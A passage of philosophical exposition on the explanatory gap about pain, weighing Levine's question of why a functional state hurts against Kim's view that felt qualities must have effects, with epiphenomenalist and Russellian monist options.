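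He also argues that scientists could discover functional definitions. They might find, for example, that pain is a functional state, even though our concept of pain doesn't tell us so. Our ability to imagine swapped feelings would then show only that the concepts differ. This would remove Kim's reason for thinking that felt qualities do nothing, but Levine would still ask why being in that functional state hurts.

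### Could a theory answer only Levine's question?

If Kim is right, any theory that explains why a brain state hurts must also imply that the hurting has effects. But this follows from the kind of explanation he allows, which defines pain by its effects and so already assumes that it has them. Another kind of explanation might not imply this. For example, the closing of the heart's valves explains the heartbeat's thump, but the thump doesn't pump blood.

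Robert Kirk's tiny electrical currents, which have no effects on the brain that produces them, are a closer comparison. If pain were such a current and someone could show why it had to hurt, their theory would answer Levine's question, and its answer to the reverse question would be that pain does nothing. A Russellian monist could reach a similar position by explaining how the natures of particles make up a pain, while accepting Denis Robinson's argument that it makes no physical difference which natures the particles have.

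So a theory could in principle answer only Levine's question, though nobody has one that does. Evidence for such a theory would also be hard to find. Researchers would have to test it against people's reports of when something hurts, but according to the theory the hurting contributes nothing to those reports. They could trust the reports only if William Robinson is right that a common cause of the pain and the report is enough for knowledge.
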